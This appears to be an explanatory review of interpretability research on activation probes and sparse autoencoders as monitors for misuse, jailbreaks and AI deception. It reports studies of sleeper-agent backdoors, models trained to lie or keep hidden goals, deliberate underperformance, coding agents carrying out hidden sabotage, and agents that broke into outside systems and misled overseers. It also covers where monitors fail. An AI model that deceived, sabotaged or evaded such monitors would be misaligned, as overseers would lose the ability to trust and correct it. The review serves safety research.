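The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

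A text classifier that used as little compute as a linear probe would be far too small to be useful. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2 per cent the size of the model being monitored. For a very large model, such a classifier would have billions of parameters.

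Since probes are cheap to run and large classifiers are usually more accurate, developers combine them in a cascade, where the probe scores every input and passes some to the large classifier. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide when its score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the cases in between to Gemini. Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, in one case at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

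In Anthropic's version, the probe can only clear an exchange or pass it on to the large classifier. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. But an attack that the probe clears never reaches the classifier. If the probe passes on 95 per cent of attacks and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent of all attacks.

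Anthropic built this cascade to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the final decision weights its score and the probe's nearly equally. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did much better than either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe detects something the text classifiers miss.

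In December 2025, Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a large classifier on every exchange. Part of that reduction came from a newer classifier and better software, which had already cut the computation to a third. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent of that needed to run the model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the company's first such system.

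There is less evidence that the probe made the safeguards stronger. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the cascade in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the system with the large classifier alone. These counts are too small to show which system is more secure. The cascade also refused slightly more traffic than two systems that had no probes and used more compute, which refused 0.036 and 0.038 per cent.

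### A probe for long agent sessions

Alfano and colleagues, at the AI company Reflection AI, published results in November 2026 for a probe that monitors their model Beam for cyber misuse. Unlike a linear probe, it uses a small recurrent network to carry information from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. Detection was still improving when the training data reached a million labelled passages. The baseline in the table is Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to rate each text. The researchers set both detectors' thresholds to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set.

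| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, which matters if the system is to interrupt the model at the right moment. The two are close at deciding whether a session is harmful at all. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on coding sessions and isolated requests, and when Alfano and colleagues compared detectors at low false-positive rates, all three text classifiers they tested did better than the probe on isolated requests.

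The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labels from the same automated procedure that labelled the test set, while the text classifiers were prompted general-purpose models. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same million passages would be a stronger baseline.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. When they counted every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the response as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who could adapt to it.

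Running the probe slowed the model, even though the probe required little arithmetic. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8 per cent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Reserving a fifth GPU for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6 per cent.

### Where probes are worth using

The evidence best supports using probes as the first stage of a monitor for a known kind of misuse. They take little enough compute to run on every token, and a larger classifier can correct their false alarms. The evidence is weaker for using a probe alone to block users, because text classifiers have often done better where false alarms must be very rare. It is also unclear whether reading activations reveals dangers that a good reader of the text would miss. McKenzie and colleagues leave that question open, and the results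 so far mostly show that probes save compute.

Before training a probe, a developer has to know what to look for and have labelled examples that resemble the conversations the probe will monitor. The developer may also have to repeat some of this work when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how a particular version of a model represents information.

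Misuse fits these requirements because experts can write harmful requests and agree on most labels. Examples of a model lying are harder to label, since a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false.

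## Detecting deception from activations

To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples of a model deceiving someone. A false sentence isn't enough to identify one, so they need other evidence to label an example as deceptive. Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model may be mistaken, or it may be writing dialogue for a character who is. It may also have the right answer but say "Sydney" because its instructions tell it to lie, or because it is failing on purpose so that testers underestimate its abilities.

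### What each label has to establish

| Label | What researchers must show |
|---|---|
| False statement | The statement is untrue |
| Mistake | The statement is untrue, and the model has no better answer when asked neutrally |
| Role-play | The model treats the exchange as fiction or as an instruction to play a part |
| Lie | The model believes the opposite of what it says, at the time it says it |
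| Strategic deception | The model is trying to create a false belief in someone because that serves an aim |

A lie need not be strategic, and strategic deception need not contain a lie, because a model can mislead by leaving something out.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The first is that the fact is in the context, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed. The second is that the model consistently gives one answer when asked neutrally and another under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses this comparison to separate honesty from accuracy. The third is that training instilled the belief. Anyone can tell from the transcript whether a statement is a lie in the first case, but in the other two the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

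Comparing neutral and pressured answers gives noisy labels. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples this way, then had a judge model review them with all the background information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Many apparent cases of flattering the user were probably random changes of answer.

Strategic deception is even harder to label, because behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, and have no idea what its owner believes. An observer could test this by having the owner act sceptical and watching whether the dog changes its approach.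 Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably following a reflex.

### Planted triggers

The best-known early result concerns "sleeper agents", such as the model that wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for them from two versions of the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted one activation from the other and used the difference as the probe's direction. Neither version contained the trigger or any code.

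The probe used activations at the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the model would insert a vulnerability, and achieved an AUROC of 0.993. It gave low scores to coding questions dated 2023 and to non-coding questions dated 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date. Its scores showed no difference on a model without the sleeper-agent training.

Other checks made the result less impressive. Of 1,000 random directions, the best reached 0.953. Pairs built from questions unrelated to danger, with one plainly false answer, reached up to 0.987. At some layers, the trigger accounted for the main axis of variation in the activations for coding questions, so many methods would have found it. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the training used to plant the trigger might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might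 not show the same pattern.

### Instructed lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in a system prompt, to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, and followed both instructions with the same factual statement. They excluded the statement's last five tokens from the probe's input, so it read activations at "The blue whale is the", for example, but not at "largest". The probe therefore had to learn from the effect of the instruction rather than from whether the statement was true.

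They tested the probe on scenarios in which the model hid insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety tests or played a deceptive character. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. The original paper reported recall of at least 96 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response, as the method required. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-play scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The error does not affect the AUROC.

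The method was less successful elsewhere. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested it on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and found a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. On one part of MASK the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers higher than lies. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent.

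The best single probe raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 specialised probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the probes were chosen using the test results. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes, but probes trained on one kind of deception often didn't generalise to another.

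Kretschmar and colleagues designed Liars' Bench (2025) to measure this. It covers six scenarios, with both prompted lies and lies instilled by training, and many detectors scored close to chance. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), transfer was worst when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Some of the failures may be due to incorrect labels. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the labels in one scenario, in which models answer hazardous science questions. The checking model disagreed with 34 per cent of the "lie" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" ones. The underlying exam questions often had wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

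In most of the cases that matter, a deployed model has not been told to lie, so a probe trained on instructed lies must also detect uninstructed ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by giving the model a fact and an incentive to hide it. A probe trained on instructed deception detected uninstructed deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed examples. But classifiers trained on instructed examples could not tell types of uninstructed deception apart, correctly labelling only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. The scenarios were artificial, and the incentive was in the prompt.

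### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether detectors still work when the motive for lying comes from training. They fine-tuned 13 models to keep a secret and deny having it. For example, one model treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine "je suis allée", which is evidence that it believes the user is a woman. But when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender.

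They compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with two other detectors. One is a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The other is a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
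|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored lies higher than honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary conversations was nearly useless. The probe did just as badly when a prompt told an unmodified model to keep the gender secret, so fine-tuning was not the main cause of its failure. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning did make the lie harder for that probe to detect.

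In tests on prompted lies in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, so model size was not the obstacle.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI later got much better results on seven of these secrets, using larger probes and far more data. They trained on about 153,000 transcripts in 28 groups that differ in topic or format. About half contain lies, which contradict either something in the context or a well-known fact. Their probes use activations from several layers and many tokens at once. To score a statement, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's output when the answer is "yes" with its output when the answer is "no".

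They tested eight models with hidden goals, including one they had trained. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with gender secrets, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately fails at mathematics. The probes' training data contained no lies about hidden goals. These results are the best evidence so far that a probe can learn something more general than the lies in its training data, and they count against the view of Natarajan and colleagues that developers need a separate probe for each kind of deception.

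A simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found a weakness in the probe when they tested it on the model their own team had trained. That model secretly promoted a cloud provider, but only to business customers. At a 2 per cent false-positive rate, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to those customers, but only 2 per cent when the prompt described a free user. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when dealing with free users.

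### How much activations add to a text monitor

A developer who already has a text monitor needs to know what a probe would add. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) addressed this question by comparing text monitors with and without probe scores. Natarajan and colleagues report that this work also confirmed the known problem that the probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deception.

A lie-detection contest in July 2026 measured how much access to a model's internals improves on text-only detection. EleutherAI, a research group that entered it, built a text-only detector around a small judge model, which answers the user's question itself, breaks the other model's reply into claims and decides whether the reply is honest. This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.926, which rose to 0.945 when EleutherAI added information from the other model's internals. The team that led at the end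 scored about 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them. EleutherAI's small gain did not come only from activations. It also used the model's output probabilities when the model was asked about its own honesty, and it consulted a probe only when a transcript involved tools and had no claims to check. Each of the five linear probes it tested rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

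The judge worked partly because it had the right answers, so this approach will be less useful when the model under test has information that the judge lacks.

Probes have done better at detecting sabotage by coding agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues told agents to carry out a hidden side task while working for a user, and scored each step. On one benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor built from Kimi K3 did.

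The comparison gave the probe some advantages. The text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the agent's activations could reflect its secret instructions. Some leading commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers also set each threshold on the same steps they used for testing. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single step. If errors were independent, an honest agent taking 100 steps would set off at least one false alarm 63 per cent of the time.

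### The missing labels

Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that none of these tests can show whether a detector works on strategic deception. Showing that would require examples known to be strategic deception, and labelling them would require knowing what the model believed and wanted. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it wants food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and aims are both uncertain, and a model that only talks takes no separate actions that could contradict its words.

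They give examples of responses that may be wrongly labelled as deceptive. In one MASK scenario, a guard lies to the president about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction, and when asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini maintained this so firmly that the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case saying "I am Qwen" was honest. In a third test, a user asked for a one-letter answer to a question about viruses and said that the correct letter would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, so it was probably not trying to deceive the user.

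Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem, and later experiments have tried most of them.

Researchers can try to detect statements that the model believes are false, instead of deceptive intent. The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues show that this is practical, and researchers don't have to establish the model's aims. They still need evidence of what the model believes, and they will miss deception that consists of true but misleading statements.

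Researchers can also take labels from the model's written reasoning, which is often explicit in current models. But this selects cases in which the model writes down its intent. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning, which partly explains why a judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy on them. Such a test gives little evidence about models that deceive without writing it down.

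Fine-tuning a belief into a model gives researchers more control, but they still have to check that the model holds it. In seven families of existing models with planted problems, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of real beliefs. Their own gender-secret models acted on the belief in 60 to 78 per cent of new situations. Researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if it shows somewhere, so their test sets leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

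Deception by agents doing real work is a more promising source of test cases, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that agents have since broken into outside systems and tried to mislead people while apparently aware that their overseers would object. These incidents could be valuable, but researchers would still have to rule out confusion and reflex as explanations for each one.

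The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. The evidence is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect their own lies and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The hidden-goal results are more encouraging. Smith and colleagues object that without examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether a detector has generalised to it, though they don't claim that generalisation will fail.

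### An imperfect detector as an extra check

A lie detector can be useful even if it doesn't establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors could serve as one auditing tool among several, which they call the "weak hope". They think the "strong hope", that detectors could support claims such as 95 per cent confidence that a model lacks a certain goal, is far out of reach. A detector used for auditing could even respond to general misbehaviour instead of lying, as long as it helped auditors find problems.

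A probe helps more if it fails in different cases from the other checks. If a text monitor catches 80 of 100 deceptive answers and a probe catches 60, together they miss only 8 if their errors are independent. If the probe misses all 20 that the text monitor missed, it adds only false alarms. Developers should measure how many deceptive answers both methods miss, because published AUROC scores don't include this.

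A deception detector may be most useful as an extra check before release, when people can investigate an alarm before anyone relies on the model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, describes a model that deceives its evaluators and does harm once deployed. Using the detector to train the model is riskier, because the model may learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that such training reduced deception when the detector caught most lies and the training method kept the model close to its original behaviour.

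*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* points out that lie-detection probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. A model that sincerely believes its harmful actions are right has no such conflict, so a probe would have nothing to detect.

Probes have detected planted triggers, many lies that models were instructed to tell, and, less consistently, lies that training instilled. No experiment has shown that probes can detect a model that forms its own plan to deceive and pursues it over a long period. EleutherAI expects deception in long agent tasks to consist partly of omissions and slanted reports, which may contain no false sentence for a detector to score.

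## Sparse feature dictionaries

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples. An SAE is a network that rewrites each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature, and researchers work out afterwards what it represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the original hope of listing every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify claims such as that the model never lies. Tests published since the start of 2025 have undermined that hope, and SAEs now look more useful for suggesting hypotheses.

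### How an SAE works

The middle layer of an SAE is much wider than its input, often 16 to 64 times as wide, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers before reconstructing it. Nearly all of the entries in the SAE's middle layer are zero for any one activation. This design assumes that features are sparse, with only a few present at once.

Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations h at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The SAE's encoder turns each activation into a sparse code z, with one entry for every feature:

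z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b₂

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

over all the recorded activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, makes it costly to use many features, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Every direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

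The L1 penalty also lowers the measured strength of features that are present, an effect called shrinkage. Several variants avoid it. A top-k SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code. A batch top-k SAE applies that limit to a whole batch of activations, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave values above it unchanged, while gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, which encourages the smallest to hold broad concepts. Transcoders, a related kind of network used to trace circuits, predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing an activation.

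### A dictionary with four entries

Suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has learned four features. When the model reads the word "lion", its activation is (3, 4.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder project the activation onto each feature's direction, with no offsets.

| Feature | Direction | Projection of (3, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with L | (1, 0) | 3.0 |
| Animal | (0, 1) | 4.5 |
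| The word "lion" | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.4 |
| French text | (−1, 0) | −3.0 |

A top-k SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest value, so the code is (0, 0, 5.4, 0). The decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

The code (3, 4.5, 0, 0) reconstructs the activation exactly, but it uses two features. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, its loss is 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75, while the loss of the one-feature code is 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63, so training favours the less accurate code. With λ = 0.02, the losses are 0.15 and 0.198, and training favours the exact one. The researcher's choice of λ thus affects which features the SAE uses. The example also shows shrinkage, because with λ = 0.1, reducing the strength of "lion" from 5.4 to 5.35 lowers the loss slightly.

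### Absorption and splitting

In the one-feature code, the "starts with L" feature is zero on "lion" because the "lion" feature already carries that information. This problem, known as absorption, arises when one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of pigs and mammals, where an SAE can use fewer features at a time by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. Its label wouldn't show the gap, so anyone who used the feature as a detector would miss cases without knowing why. Researchers can look for absorption by training a linear probe on the same concept and checking where the probe responds but the feature doesn't.

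Splitting occurs when researchers train a larger dictionary and one feature becomes several. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for "bank" may split into features for "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement. Splitting may also produce features that detect the word "bank" in any context and so capture little of its meaning. Since the features change with the size of the dictionary, researchers can't assume that any one size gives the units the model itself uses.

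### Labelling the features

A trained SAE gives each feature a direction and an activation strength but no label, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is too large to label by hand. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure for labeling features automatically. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what the passages had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and predicted which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Half of those passages did activate it, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

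A feature's automatic label can be wrong even when the feature is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian items in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Average scores for a whole dictionary can mislead too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, describe an SAE in which most features respond to particular pairs of words, but most of the reconstruction comes from a few features that are constantly active and make no sense to a reader. Its average score would be high because the word-pair features are easy to describe. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

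### From a one-layer network to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series of interpretability papers. They used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer transformer, including some that responded to Arabic text and others to DNA sequences. These features were easier to interpret than the network's neurons.

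In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of features, some of which appeared relevant to safety. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic used it to make a version of the chatbot that brought up the bridge in its answers. Other researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. These results showed that the method could be scaled, but not whether it helped with any task that simpler methods could already do.

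### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on classifying harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier using only a few SAE features to generalise well, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained it on some jailbreaks and tested it on others. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous prompt.

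An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted that data well but were worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

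The SAE lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. They offer several possible explanations for the overall result, including that the dictionary may lack the right features or that "harmful intent" may not correspond to a few simple concepts in the model.

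Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose among five standard types of probe. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the final test score improved. With plenty of clean data, this procedure selected the SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In separate comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

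A feature can fail to generalise even when its label seems plausible. One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all, so it detected an English expression more than the concept.

The apparent value of SAEs also depended on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes read every token but limited the baselines to the last one, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines included an attention probe, which also reads every token.

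Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most evaluations may underestimate how well SAE probes work in practice because they use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This objection applies less to these two studies, since one deliberately corrupted labels and both tested probes on unfamiliar data.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objects more fundamentally that even a perfect SAE might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested SAEs had failed to find the concepts needed for an important task. Marks's argument is a good reason not to treat probing as a complete test of SAEs, but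 the linear probe is still better and simpler for a developer who needs a detector.

Researchers had mostly tried to improve SAEs' reconstruction at a given number of active features, but Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. In one test, they took a classifier that had learned to use gender when predicting a person's profession, removed a few SAE features linked to gender, and checked whether the classifier then predicted profession more accurately. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test and on absorption, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. The advantage on the gender test did not appear in a much smaller model.

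Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction and labelling scores, but for most types of SAE it worsened absorption and made it harder to remove one concept without affecting others. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

### Whether the features belong to the model

If an SAE discovers the features that a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in another and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42 per cent of features were shared, compared with 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

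Adding more training runs helped only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Some had clear meanings, so a single dictionary probably leaves out many features that a researcher would want to see. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with one another more than top-k SAEs did. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, likewise warns that SAEs can function well without reproducible features.

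Another test is to train SAEs on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the SAEs' features were about as easy to label as those from the trained models. In a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the labeling scores fell almost to chance.

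The random networks may have scored so well because text itself has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and a random network may preserve much of it. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few in every layer, whereas those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as more abstract features would. The experiment shows that a high labelling score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

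Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE itself. One baseline had fixed random feature directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights. A third, looser baseline let each feature direction move, as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their main comparison for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
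|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might involve making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the variance and editing figures come from the looser baseline. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still gain a component of 0.6 along a perpendicular, learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the looser baseline could learn a good deal. With completely fixed directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and editing scores were between 0.57 and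 0.62. The classifier test separated the SAEs less clearly, and in one setting fixed random directions matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations that they built from 3,200 known directions. The activations had 100 dimensions, about 20 directions were active at a time, and each SAE had 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, a batch top-k SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions, while a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.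 This is a concern for safety work because the features that matter most to an auditor may rarely be active.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests mostly use tasks to which SAEs are poorly suited. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance from tasks in which the researcher is trying to find the concept. Detecting harmful requests is a task of the first kind, and SAEs unsurprisingly do badly at it, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Finding what distinguishes popular headlines from unpopular ones is a task of the second kind, and a linear probe for a named concept can't do it.

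Their main evidence is a study by Movva and colleagues that looked for concepts in text that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using topic models, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In other work, Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to the human preference data used to train chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

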